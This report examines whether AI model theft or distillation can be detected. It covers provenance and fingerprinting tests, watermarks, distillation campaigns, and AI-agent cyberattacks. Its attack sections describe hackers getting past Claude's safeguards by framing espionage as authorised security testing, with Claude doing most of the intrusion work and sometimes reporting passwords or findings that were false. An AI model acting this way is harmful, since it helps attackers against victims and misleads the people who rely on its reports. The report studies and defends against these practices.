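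Independent writers are more cautious than the agencies about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The analysis of R1 cited above attributes the model's performance mainly to reinforcement learning, clever engineering and "mixture of experts", a design that saves computing power by using only part of a model for each token. The analysis was written in a hurry, soon after the release, and couldn't have drawn on evidence from provider logs. Just Security cites the Brookings Institution for the view that large-scale distillation "may partly explain" how Chinese laboratories come close to American performance with far less computing power. Nobody outside the companies seems able to say how much it explains.

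The published volumes don't show how much the copying helped. According to its technical report, DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens in V3's main training run. Even ten billion distilled tokens would be less than a thousandth of that. But developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions in later stages that need far less data, where a modest number of well-chosen examples can matter a great deal. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude could have been a real help or a minor experiment.

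The agencies have a weaker case when they call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the distilled data. DeepSeek's report states that the figure covers only V3's final training and excludes earlier research. Buying the data would also have added little, since Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens, or $15,000 per billion, for answers from the Claude Sonnet models on the list. The agencies' objection makes sense only if "true cost" includes what American companies spent to build their models.

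### How providers caught them

The campaigns were hard to detect by looking at individual accounts. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts averages fewer than 700 each, which a keen programmer could reach in a few months. In Anthropic's example of a typical prompt, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, and many honest customers send something similar. Anthropic's staff became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

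Detection mostly consists of finding accounts that belong together. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in step. According to Help Net Security, the agencies advise providers to look for accounts that run day and night without human pauses, new subscriptions that reach maximum usage immediately, and sudden changes in identifying details across a group of accounts. Each of these signs has innocent explanations. A company that processes documents automatically will also run all night, and a legitimate reseller may send many customers' traffic through a few accounts.

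Anthropic found one proxy network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the operators replaced it. The NSA, CISA and FBI say the distilling companies also had software that switched to another provider or cloud platform when one blocked them. No single provider would then see the whole campaign, so the agencies want providers to share network addresses, query volumes and timing patterns. Anthropic says that other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms, and that this helped it attribute some of the campaigns.

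No one can say how many campaigns providers missed. The published totals cover only detected accounts, and a smaller or more patient distiller might have gone unnoticed.

Even so, the distillers were easier to catch than a holder of stolen weights would be, because they needed so many answers from the providers' servers. Investigators therefore have months of repeated behaviour to compare, and can still find a campaign weeks after missing its start. They can also watch how the operators react to changes, as Anthropic did when MiniMax switched to the new Claude model, or quietly alter the answers and see whether anyone notices. If Moonshot's staff had been running Claude on their own machines, Anthropic would never have received the metadata that matched their public profiles.

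## Recognising a model from its outputs or its weights

A collector with no accounts to watch can still sometimes get text that a suspect model wrote, query the model, or even obtain its files. Researchers have found several ways to recognise a model from such material, mostly because developers want to know who is breaking their licences. One is to look for a *model fingerprint*, a feature of the outputs or weights that identifies the model. Another is to run a *provenance test*, a statistical test of whether one model derives from another.

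The evidence gets stronger as the collector's access improves. A few texts from a suspect model can suggest that it resembles a known one. Its weights can show almost beyond doubt whether it descends from the known model, but a thief guards the weights most closely.

### Working from a few texts

Language models differ in the words and phrases they tend to use. In 2024, ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "such as", while Claude often used "according to" and "based on". *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a program could learn such differences well enough to identify which model wrote a text.

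Researchers gave the same prompts to five chat models (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek) and collected 11,000 answers from each. They used 10,000 labelled answers from each model to train a classifier, a smaller language model, to identify which of the five wrote an answer. On the remaining answers, held back for testing, the classifier named the right model 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing.

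Sun and colleagues altered the texts to find out which features identified the model. Shuffling the words lowered accuracy only to 88.9 per cent, so word choice carries much of the signal. Accuracy stayed above 91 per cent when another model paraphrased the answers or translated them into Chinese. It dropped to 58.1 per cent for summaries, still well above chance.

These figures are impressive, but the classifier had an easier job than a collector would, because it chose among five models and the right answer was always on the list. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training and then tested the classifier on Grok's answers, it attributed 82.8 per cent of them to ChatGPT. Elon Musk has admitted that xAI used OpenAI's output in training, but this result is weak evidence of it, because classifiers also tended to attribute Claude's and Gemini's answers to ChatGPT when those models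 were left out. They attributed 76 per cent of DeepSeek's answers to Phi-4, a small Microsoft model. A classifier of this kind can't answer "none of these", so it picks the most similar model on its list, even if the resemblance is slight.

A collector may also need to know which version of a model a rival holds, and the method is less accurate at identifying versions. When choosing among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, the classifier was right 59.8 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

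The more serious problem for anyone investigating theft is that distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, also passes on the other model's writing habits. Sun and colleagues trained two different models on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier could tell the two apart 96.5 per cent of the time before this training but only 59.8 per cent afterwards, when guessing would score 50 per cent. They also trained one copy of a Qwen model on answers from Meta's Llama and another on answers from Google's Gemma, and a classifier then told the two copies apart with 98.9 per cent accuracy. So if a Chinese model writes like Claude, the resemblance could equally come from distillation or from theft.

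A developer can do better by using the order in which it fed training data to its model, which outsiders don't know. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) builds on the observation that models memorise recent training examples slightly better than older ones. (A palimpsest is a reused manuscript on which traces of earlier writing survive.) Developers usually shuffle their data at random before training, so a separately trained model shouldn't reflect that order, even if its makers used the same data.

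The test by Kuditipudi and colleagues is meant to rule out the innocent explanation, or null hypothesis, that the suspect text has nothing to do with the developer's training run. The result is a p-value, the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if the null hypothesis is true. In one version, they look for runs of eight tokens that appear in both the suspect text and the training data, and check whether more of the matches come from late in training than from early on. They say this needs several hundred thousand tokens of text, but in their results the median p-value was still 0.3 at 640,000 tokens and fell below the usual 0.05 threshold only at 1.28 million, about as much text as ten novels.

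Another version needs far less text but much more computing. The developer repeats the last part of its training run several times with the data in a different order, then checks whether the suspect text is more probable under the original model than under the reruns. With toy models trained on children's stories, 320 tokens were enough for p-values below 0.001. With a real model of seven billion weights, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but the middle half of the results ranged from about one in a million to 0.06, partly because only two reruns were available for comparison. In the toy tests, the method could no longer reliably identify a copied model after further training on about 1 per cent as much data as the original run had used.

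Repeating even 1 per cent of a frontier model's training several times would be expensive, but a government that badly wanted to know who wrote a few pages of text might pay for it.

### Putting questions to the suspect

If a collector can query the suspect model, for instance because a company sells access to it, they can choose the prompts. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test for this situation that requires neither the weights nor knowledge of the training data.

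The tester writes a few thousand short random prompts whose next word is hard to predict. A prompt like "The capital of France is" would be useless because every decent model continues it the same way. The tester gives each prompt to the suspect model, the suspected parent and a set of unrelated *control* models, and records only the first token of each answer. The statistic is agreement, the share of prompts on which two models give the same first token. The suspect's agreement with the suspected parent is μ, and its agreement with each control model is μ₁, μ₂ and so on.

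For each control *i*, the null hypothesis is that μ ≤ μᵢ, that is, the suspect agrees with its supposed parent no more than with that unrelated model. A standard two-proportion z-test gives a p-value for each control. Nikolić and colleagues declare a match only if they can reject all of these hypotheses, with stricter thresholds to allow for the number of comparisons, so that luck in the choice of prompts should produce a false match at most 5 per cent of the time.

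Suppose the suspect model agrees with the supposed parent on 1,500 of 3,000 prompts and with the closest of ten controls on 1,350. The gap is only five percentage points, but it is almost four times the expected random error, and the p-value is about 0.00005. The strictest threshold with ten controls is 0.005, so the suspect easily fails the test.

Nikolić and colleagues tried their test on two collections totalling more than 600 public models. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95 per cent of the matches it reported were right (its *precision*), and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the true derivations (its *recall*). When they named a single suspected parent in advance, as a collector looking for a particular stolen model would, precision was close to 100 per cent. The largest model tested had four billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have, so these rates may not apply to them.

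The test measures similarity between models, whether or not it comes from descent. In the larger collection, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised recall from 56 to 77 per cent but lowered precision from 95 to 92, although more data normally makes a statistical test more reliable. The extra prompts revealed small similarities that were real but had other causes. Two medical models, for example, may agree because their makers trained them on the same textbooks.

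The 5 per cent limit covers errors from an unlucky selection of prompts, not mistakes of this kind. Concluding that an "unusually similar" model is "derived" depends on choosing good controls. With only four controls picked at random from the larger and more varied collection, fewer than one in ten declared matches was correct.

Comparing outputs can also fail to show that one model was built from another. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured how far other models' predictions differed from those of Llama 2. Code Llama, which Meta built from Llama 2, differed more than the original Llama, which Meta had trained separately.

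One well-chosen question can sometimes reveal more about a model's origin than thousands of random ones. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) describes a case in which investigators suspected that Llama3-V derived from a model in the Chinese MiniCPM family. They asked it to read rare ancient Chinese inscriptions that the suspected parent could read. Very few developers would have had the training data for that, so a correct answer was hard to explain without copying. However, this method requires knowing what unusual material the original model was trained on, and usually only its developer knows that.

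Newer tests are meant to work even when the suspect model runs under different settings from the original, such as hidden instructions from the company offering the service. *Stemma* (2026) describes one in which the examiner needs full access to the known model but only ordinary text answers from the suspect. Like the work of Nikolić and colleagues, *Stemma* assumes that whoever runs the suspect model isn't adapting it to evade the test. That is reasonable for a start-up that ignores a licence, but a state hiding a stolen model may well adapt it.

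### When the suspect reveals its probabilities

Before choosing a token, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could produce next. Some services show customers these probabilities, which makes the training-order test much more powerful. The developer can measure the probability the suspect model assigns to passages from the developer's own training run, instead of waiting for the model to repeat a phrase from the training data.

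If the suspect derives from the developer's model, it should assign slightly higher probability to passages from late in that model's training than to earlier ones. If it does not, passages' probability and their position in training should be almost uncorrelated. The test uses Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely the ranking of passages by probability agrees with their ranking by position. Some passages are easier for any model to predict, so Kuditipudi and colleagues reduce this noise by subtracting an unrelated model's score.

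The correlations were tiny, mostly between 0.001 and 0.1, but they were clear over many thousands of passages. The tests covered more than 40 models that other people had built by training the public Pythia and OLMo models further. In all but six cases the p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower, meaning that a result at least that strong would have at most a one in a hundred million chance of occurring under the null hypothesis. Three of the weakest results came from models that had become much worse than the originals at predicting text in general.

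The test also revealed an error in the documentation of a widely used Pythia model. The model was listed as trained on a deduplicated version of the dataset, but the order in which it had memorised the data matched the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

This approach is attractive because the developer knows the false alarm rate exactly. It made the random shuffle itself, so nobody has to argue about whether the controls were suitable or whether the two companies used similar data. If the service returns only text, the developer can still estimate the probabilities from the answers. But an intelligence agency can't run the test without the developer's training records, which developers are reluctant to hand over. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of them, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

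It is less clear how the test would treat a distilled model, because the derived models in the experiments all started from the original's weights. The text experiments show that a model's outputs carry faint traces of its training order, so a model trained on enough of those outputs might pick up some of the pattern. A very strong result would probably point to copied weights, but a weak one could come from either copying or distillation.

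### Comparing the weights

It is much easier to tell whether one model was derived from another when both sets of weights are available. Developers fill a model with random numbers before training, so chance largely decides which of the thousands of small units in each layer ends up doing which job. Unit 4,000 in one model may do the job that unit 12 does in another. Even if two separately trained models learn from the same data and behave almost identically, there is no reason to expect their units to line up. But if somebody trains an existing model further, its units mostly keep the same jobs.

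Zhu and colleagues turned this into a test whose null hypothesis is that the two models began from independent random numbers. They pair each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the same layer of the other, using no unit twice. If one model derives from the other, unit 1 should pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. Spearman's correlation measures how closely each layer's pairing follows that order, and a standard formula combines the layers' p-values.

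They tried it on the 210 possible pairs of 21 models with the same design as the smaller Llama models, and it identified all 69 related pairs. For models derived from Llama 2, the p-values were too small for the computer's number format, which stops at about 10⁻³⁰⁸. When they compared Llama 2 with four separately trained models, the two main versions of the test gave p-values from 0.16 to 0.88, as expected for unrelated models.

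The match also held after a lot of further training. Llemma, one of the related models, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2's developers had originally used.

Zhu and colleagues also checked that similar training alone doesn't cause a false alarm. They trained two models of the same design on the same data, changing only the random starting numbers and the data order, and compared them at four stages with four versions of the test. One of the sixteen p-values, 0.027, fell below 0.05, but about one in twenty would do so by chance, and 0.027 is far larger than 10⁻³⁰⁸.

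The paper's definition of independence is its most useful point for a theft investigation. If a laboratory trains a student model from its own random starting weights on a teacher model's outputs, the two models count as independent, however similar their outputs are. A match therefore rules out ordinary distillation as the whole explanation.

A match doesn't show which model was copied from the other, or whether both descend from a third that anyone can download, though the models' dates and the developer's saved checkpoints will often settle that. It also doesn't show how the holder got the file. When Zhu and colleagues compared Llama 2 with Miqu, a model that had leaked from the French company Mistral, the test confirmed that Miqu derived from Llama 2 but couldn't have shown that Miqu was leaked.

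The researchers' main test can fail if somebody has deliberately disguised a copy, so they built a second test that is harder to fool and also works across different model architectures. The second test has no mathematical guarantee on its false-alarm rate, but it behaved as it should on all 141 unrelated pairs. It also still recognised a derived model after the researchers had retrained individual parts of it from scratch.

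*AttnDiff* (2026) identifies a model's family from the way its internal attention shifts when somebody changes one word of a prompt to create a contradiction. Zhang and Goldstein compare models one table of numbers at a time, usually starting with the embeddings, which represent each token in the model's vocabulary. They find that this one table is usually enough to recognise a copy, even after trillions of tokens of further training, unless somebody has disguised it. A developer that would never lend its whole model to an intelligence service might agree to lend a single table.

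If a thief hasn't changed the weights at all, none of these statistics is necessary. An examiner can compare the files directly.

### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

In a dispute from July 2025, an accusation went further than the test behind it could support. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) claimed that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model by "upcycling" Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Upcycling means turning an ordinary model into a mixture-of-experts model and training it further. Huawei said it had trained Pangu from scratch.

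One simple method compares the spread of two models' weights. Each layer of a language model has four tables of weights, known as Q, K, V and O, that control how it relates one part of a text to another. The method calculates the standard deviation of each table, a measure of how widely its numbers are spread. Plotting these figures layer by layer gives four curves for each model, one for each type of table. The method then rescales the curves and calculates how closely one model's curves follow the other's.

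The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match. Most other pairs among the twelve models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7, and pairs within the Qwen family scored between 0.4 and 0.9. So Pangu appeared closer to a competitor's model than most Qwen models are to each other.

Outsiders knew very little about Yoon and colleagues, who published under the name HonestAGI. According to zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the Chinese business site TMTPost, the post's unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, where it had been posted, but The Decoder found an archived copy. Anyone with the two sets of weights can repeat the calculation, so none of this makes the numbers wrong.

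Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab responded within a day, saying that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The accusation mattered to Huawei partly because it was presenting Pangu as the first large model built entirely on its own Ascend chips.

None of the other evidence was decisive. Huawei's published code contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". This shows that Huawei's engineers reused some of Alibaba's code, which its licence allows, but not that they reused the model's weights. ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025), a digest of Chinese news, also notes a former employee's claim that Pangu reused elements of Qwen. A former employee could know this directly but may also have a grievance. The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba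 owns, also covered the dispute in *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags*.

The test reduces Qwen2.5-14B's fourteen billion weights to 192 numbers, four for each of 48 layers. Neighbouring layers tend to resemble each other, so these numbers provide even fewer independent pieces of evidence. The comparison group was also small, with twelve models. Yoon and colleagues cite the fingerprint's survival through Pangu's 13 trillion training tokens as evidence that it withstands very long training, but this assumes what they set out to prove.

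Later work supports the method more strongly than their own paper does. In a benchmark comparison by Zhang and Goldstein, it distinguished related from unrelated models with 99.6 per cent accuracy. But *Who Built This Model?* (2026) reports that similarity scores are higher among models of the same series because those models share a design and a training process, and that this method's scores partly cluster near the top. If Huawei's engineers borrowed much of Qwen's design along with its code, that could raise the score even if they copied no weights.

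The correlation was a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that Huawei copied the weights. A proper independence test would be much better evidence, and anyone with the skill can run one because both companies published their models. Even a clear match wouldn't make this a case of theft, because Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B under a licence that allows others to modify it. Huawei's offence would be claiming to have trained its model from scratch. With a stolen American model, only the developer would have the original to compare, and everyone else would have to trust the developer's result or persuade it to let an outside examiner run the test.

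### Marks that a developer plants

The fingerprints described so far are accidental, but a developer can also plant one, for example by training its model to give a particular reply to a secret phrase.

A matching reply from a suspect model is stronger evidence when the reply is less likely to arise any other way. If the answer to a secret nonsense phrase, or trigger, is a random string of 64 binary digits, an unrelated model has about one chance in 18 billion billion of producing it. A model distilled from the original would probably not produce it either, because the distillers would have had to send the phrase to the original and train on its answer. A working trigger is one of the few tests that can point to copied weights using only a chat window. The test works only while the phrase stays secret, and a thief who reached the weights may also have found the list of triggers.

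An *output watermark* marks the text instead of the model. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, changing the split from one token to the next, and the provider's software slightly favours green tokens. Readers won't notice the bias, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, 200 tokens of ordinary text should contain about 100 green ones. Chance would produce 140 or more about once in a hundred million such texts.

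A watermark in a rival's text is weak evidence that the rival stole the model's weights. The provider's software adds the watermark when the model runs, so a thief who runs the weights with other software produces unmarked text. A watermark in a rival's documents suggests that somebody there used the provider's own service. A student model trained on many watermarked answers might also reproduce the pattern faintly, which would point to distillation through the interface. Researchers have imitated watermarks, so a third party could also forge one to frame someone.

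Further training can also weaken planted marks. Kuditipudi and colleagues note that it often destroys watermarks built into a base model. Yoon and colleagues say that existing fingerprints often do not survive long continued training, though they were promoting their own method. Natural traces have done better in published tests. All of the Llama 2 derivatives that Zhu and colleagues examined still matched, as did about six in seven of the Pythia and OLMo derivatives at the strict threshold of 10⁻⁸. Developers who plant a trigger would be wise not to rely on it alone.

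### A model that gives the wrong name

People often become suspicious of a model because it gives the wrong name. After DeepSeek released V3, users reported that it sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, and many took this as proof of copying.

The name a model gives for itself is weak evidence of its origin. A language model has no way to look up who made it, so when asked, it produces a likely answer based on its training and any instructions the operator has added. Since late 2022 people have posted huge numbers of ChatGPT conversations online, including many in which it gives its name. A developer that collects text from the web will pick these up without sending OpenAI a request, and unless the developer trains its model to give another name, the model may well answer "ChatGPT".

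The name a model gives itself is even less useful for separating theft from distillation. Its value as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. Suppose that a stolen copy would call itself ChatGPT in 60 per cent of conversations and a distilled student in 50 per cent. The ratio is then 1.2, so seeing the name should barely raise an analyst's estimate that the model was stolen. A careful thief would also have changed the name, which takes a single line of instructions, so a wrong name is better evidence of carelessness than of theft.

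### Telling a copy from a student

Most evidence from outputs has this problem, because a successful student resembles its teacher in many of the ways a stolen copy would. The table shows what an examiner should expect under each explanation. The entries for triggers and watermarks are reasoned estimates, not measured rates.

| Finding | The rival runs stolen weights | The rival distilled through the interface | The rival trained independently |
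|---|---|---|---|
| The texts have the known model's habits | Likely | Likely | Possible, if the training data overlap |
| Answers agree with the known model far more than with controls | Likely | Likely | Uncommon with well-chosen controls |
| A secret trigger works | Likely, unless later training has erased it | Very unlikely | Practically impossible |
| The texts carry the provider's watermark | Unlikely | Possible, but faint | Very unlikely |
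| The model uses the known model's name | Depends on how careful the thief is | Fairly common | Possible, from text on the web |
| The weights match | Nearly certain | No, if the student began from its own random numbers | No |

An effect called *subliminal learning* helps to show why a shared starting model matters so much. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiments, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They told a teacher model to be obsessed with something, such as cats, and then had it write only continuations of number sequences. A student model trained on those numbers sometimes acquired the obsession, although the data never mentioned cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a small Qwen model.

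The effect matters for provenance because Cloud and colleagues saw it when teacher and student started from the same model, and generally not when they started from different ones. Training on the numbers apparently shifts the student's weights in a direction that produces the effect only in a model with the same internal arrangement.

If a laboratory trains its own model on Claude's answers, the model should pick up what is visible in the text, such as Claude's vocabulary and way of reasoning, but little else. If the laboratory trains a stolen copy of Claude on those answers, the copy could pick up hidden traits too. In principle, a developer could use this to test whether a rival's model began as a copy of its own, if the rival lets customers train the model on their own data. The developer would supply number sequences generated by a version of its model that has a particular trait, then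 check whether the trait appears in the rival's model.

It would be unwise to base an accusation on such a test yet. The 2026 paper argues that the effect is an artefact of LoRA, a low-compute training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and adjusts a small set of extra ones. The paper used open-weight models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, so it couldn't check the OpenAI results in the same way. If the paper is right, a failed transfer might only mean that the service used a different training method.

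Even a perfect comparison of weights would miss a stolen model that a laboratory used only to produce training data for another model. If the new model was trained from randomly initialised weights, its weights wouldn't match the stolen model's, and its outputs would be just as consistent with the laboratory having collected the training data through proxy accounts.

### When there is nothing to test

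All of these methods need outputs or weights from the suspect model. These were easy to get in the published experiments, which used public models that anyone could download or query. Outsiders may not be able to get either if a state runs a stolen model on a closed network.

Outsiders may still get something by accident or through espionage. A source might copy a file, or an officer might paste a paragraph into a public document. Hackers who use the model may leave text and code on their victims' machines, though usually in small amounts and after a person has edited them. A collector with one such paragraph could use only the weakest methods described here, and would first have to guess which model to compare it with. If the thief took an unreleased model, the developer may be the only one able to make the comparison, and it may not know about the theft.

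## What cyberattacks reveal about the model behind them

Hackers can't completely hide what a stolen model does in an attack, because the attack has to reach someone else's computers. According to TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026), analysts saw AI used in more stages of state-aligned intrusions in the first half of 2026 than before. Analysts have generally been better at reconstructing what the model did than at identifying which model it was.

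### What an attack leaves behind

In an attack of this kind, a program called an *agent framework* connects the model to the hackers' tools. The framework sends the model the goal and whatever the hackers have found so far. The model replies with a next step, such as trying a stolen password on a mail server, and the framework carries it out and sends back the result. This loop may run thousands of times.

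The victim's logs record the scans, logins and malicious programs, but normally not the prompts. The server where the hackers run the framework keeps copies of the prompts, and the machines that run the model also receive them. Without a provider's records, outsiders need access to the hackers' machines to read the prompts.

Hackers sometimes carelessly expose records of how they use AI models. In June 2026, analysts at the security company Hunt.io were tracing servers that control a piece of malware when they found an open directory, a folder anyone could browse over the internet. Hunt.io's *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek to Target Government* (2026) says it held attack scripts, logs of the operation and victims' source code. A month later, the company found three more open directories on a server in Hong Kong. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes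 AI Agent Running Unattended* describes how Hermes, a freely available framework, was mapping the ministry's network on its own. Trend Micro analysts used leaked conversations between hackers and their AI agent. The conversations recorded break-ins at six Mexican government bodies in nine days.

| What investigators recover | What it can reveal about the model | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and session logs | Its tasks, its answers and sometimes its name | Hackers who host a model can give it any name |
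| The framework's settings | Which model the hackers told the framework to call | They may have changed the setting since the attack |
| The address or key of a model service | The provider, which can look up the account | A reseller's address identifies only the reseller |
| Code and text that the model wrote | A resemblance to a known model | Samples are often short, and people edit them |
| Timing | That software was probably choosing the steps | Many models can work at that speed |

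If the hackers were running stolen weights, the settings would probably contain an address on their own network and a model name they chose. The settings would look the same if they were running a freely available model.

The name of the product used in an attack doesn't establish which model was behind it. Claude Code, for example, runs on the user's computer, and users can make it use another company's model by changing a setting. Hackers may also use several models at once. Deepwatch's *Chinese State-Sponsored; Artificial Intelligence; LLM; Agentic Frameworks; Espionage* calls the June operation "split-model". An investigator who identifies one model therefore can't assume that it did the difficult parts.

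### When the hackers rent the model

In the best-documented case, the hackers used a provider's own service. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign running on Claude and spent ten days working out its extent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

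Anthropic could see both the hackers' prompts and Claude's replies. The hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it. A person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

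The company estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. It bases this partly on the pace, which peaked at several operations per second. Claude also took in far more data than it produced, which suggests it was sorting stolen files rather than explaining things to a person.

The victims would have found this much harder to work out. They might have noticed the speed, but ordinary scanning software is fast too, and the hackers relied overwhelmingly on widely used open-source security tools. From inside one victim's network, GTG-1002 could have looked like a busy human team with good scripts.

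Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, so it knew the hackers had used that model but couldn't tell whether they also used others. It found signs that they later passed their access to other teams, which may not have used Claude at all. The published report contains no network addresses or other technical details that would let outsiders check the link to the Chinese state, so readers have to take Anthropic's word for who the hackers were.

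Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a discovery. This was a nuisance for the hackers, and it can also mislead investigators. An agent's notes may describe break-ins that never happened, so investigators who recover only the notes have to check them against the victims' records.

### When no provider describes the attack

TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, studied Chinese state-affiliated groups without access to an AI provider's records. It found that the groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and to develop advanced malware, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. This doesn't show that AI caused the increase, since the groups may also have hired people or received new orders.

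Headlines linked DeepSeek to the attacks more firmly than TeamT5's researchers could. The researchers couldn't always tell which model the hackers had used, according to OODA Loop's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say*. They said more generally that DeepSeek's models are popular with Chinese hackers because they perform well and users can customise them. According to CybersecAsia's *Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled cyberattacks using inexpensive open-source AI* (2026), experienced hackers used Chinese models with limited safeguards to automate reconnaissance and write malware. Neither task alone shows which model was used.

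The Israeli firm Dream had far more material on a single attack but still couldn't identify the model. While tracking hackers in July 2026, its researchers found an online archive of 1,395 files, about 160 megabytes, from a four-day intrusion into an Asian government's systems. Dream didn't name the country, but Ynetnews' *Taiwan confirms AI-driven attack after Israeli firm investigation* (2026) reports that Taiwan later confirmed it had detected AI-assisted attacks on its agencies in July.

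According to the technology news site Tom's Hardware's summary of Dream's findings, the agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. They then moved on to the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты самостоятельно провели 12 волн атак на госсистемы Тайваня, взломав 85 аккаунтов*, a Russian-language account of the same findings, describes twelve waves of attack. The framework ran up to eight agents at a time, gave each a separate task and used the results of one wave to plan the next.

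Dream could tell that the hackers had built their system from Hermes and OpenClaw, another free framework. Both work with many different models, so identifying them didn't show which model was making the decisions. According to *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), Taiwan's digital ministry also named OpenClaw but not a model, and described a "hybrid approach" that combined AI agents with conventional hacking. The hackers' working notes were in Simplified Chinese, which Dream took as a strong sign of a link to China, though it didn't attribute the attack to any group or country.

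The files contain one weak clue about the model. As in the GTG-1002 campaign, the hackers got past its safeguards by calling the attack an authorised security test. They would have had little need for that story if someone had retrained the model to accept such requests. But a stolen model that nobody had modified would still be trained to refuse them, so the clue doesn't show whether the model was stolen, rented or downloaded.

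It is also not clear that the attack required a frontier model. The agents studied sample code for the government's login system and found possible weaknesses, but none led to a confirmed break-in. They got in through much simpler mistakes, including an application with three entry points that required no password. Kevin Surace, a security executive quoted in SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems*, called the attack "near-autonomous" because people still chose the targets and assembled the framework.

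A developer that suspected its own model was involved could try a statistical test on the text in the archive, if enough of the 160 megabytes is the model's own writing rather than downloaded code or victims' data.

### Does it matter whether the maker reports misuse?

Kang Lee, who works on technology and geopolitics in Asia at the Institute for Security and Technology, argues in *Dark models* (2026) that attacks using Chinese models are harder to trace and stop than attacks using Anthropic's or OpenAI's. His reason is that the companies behind the Chinese models don't report criminal use of their products. Hackers also like these models because they are cheap and have weaker safeguards. TeamT5's chief analyst called DeepSeek "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails".

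The comparison between GTG-1002 and the Taiwanese intrusion supports Lee, since investigators knew which model was used only in the case where its maker came forward. But his argument doesn't distinguish between hackers who use DeepSeek's own service and those who download the weights and run them on their own machines. DeepSeek can see requests sent to its service and could report misuse there. A promise to report misuse would make no difference when hackers run the model themselves, because DeepSeek can't see those requests.

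An American developer whose weights are stolen is in that second position. Anthropic might be eager to report an attack that used a stolen copy of Claude, but it wouldn't receive the attacker's prompts. Lee's conclusion therefore also applies to stolen weights, but for a different reason. Diplomatic pressure on AI companies to disclose misuse might help with hosted models, but not with stolen ones.

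When hackers use stolen weights, investigators can't get help from the model provider, which is one useful source on who the hackers are but almost the only reliable source on which model they used. Investigators have identified hackers for decades from their servers, malware and mistakes, without a provider's help. Lee describes QTFY, a contractor group working for a company whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army. American investigators exposed the group, whose scanning platform predated AI agents, in August 2026. It had been operating since May 2018, so this kind of tracing can be slow.

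They also lose early warning. Anthropic notified organisations attacked by GTG-1002, some of which may not have known about the break-ins. If the group had been running its own copy of Claude, the victims would have had to discover the break-ins themselves.

A stolen model is in one respect easier to investigate than an unknown one, because its developer wants to help. If investigators recover enough of the model's output, or ideally a copy of its files, they can take it to a company that holds the original.

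### The American hacking tools that turned up in Chinese operations

Something similar has already happened with stolen or captured hacking tools. In August 2016, an unknown group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing tools that had belonged to the Equation Group, which researchers believe to be a unit of the NSA. The last large batch came out in April 2017. Two years later, Symantec's *Buckeye* revealed that another hacking group had used some of these tools before the Shadow Brokers released them. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak* says researchers have linked that group, which Symantec calls Buckeye, to China's Ministry of State Security.

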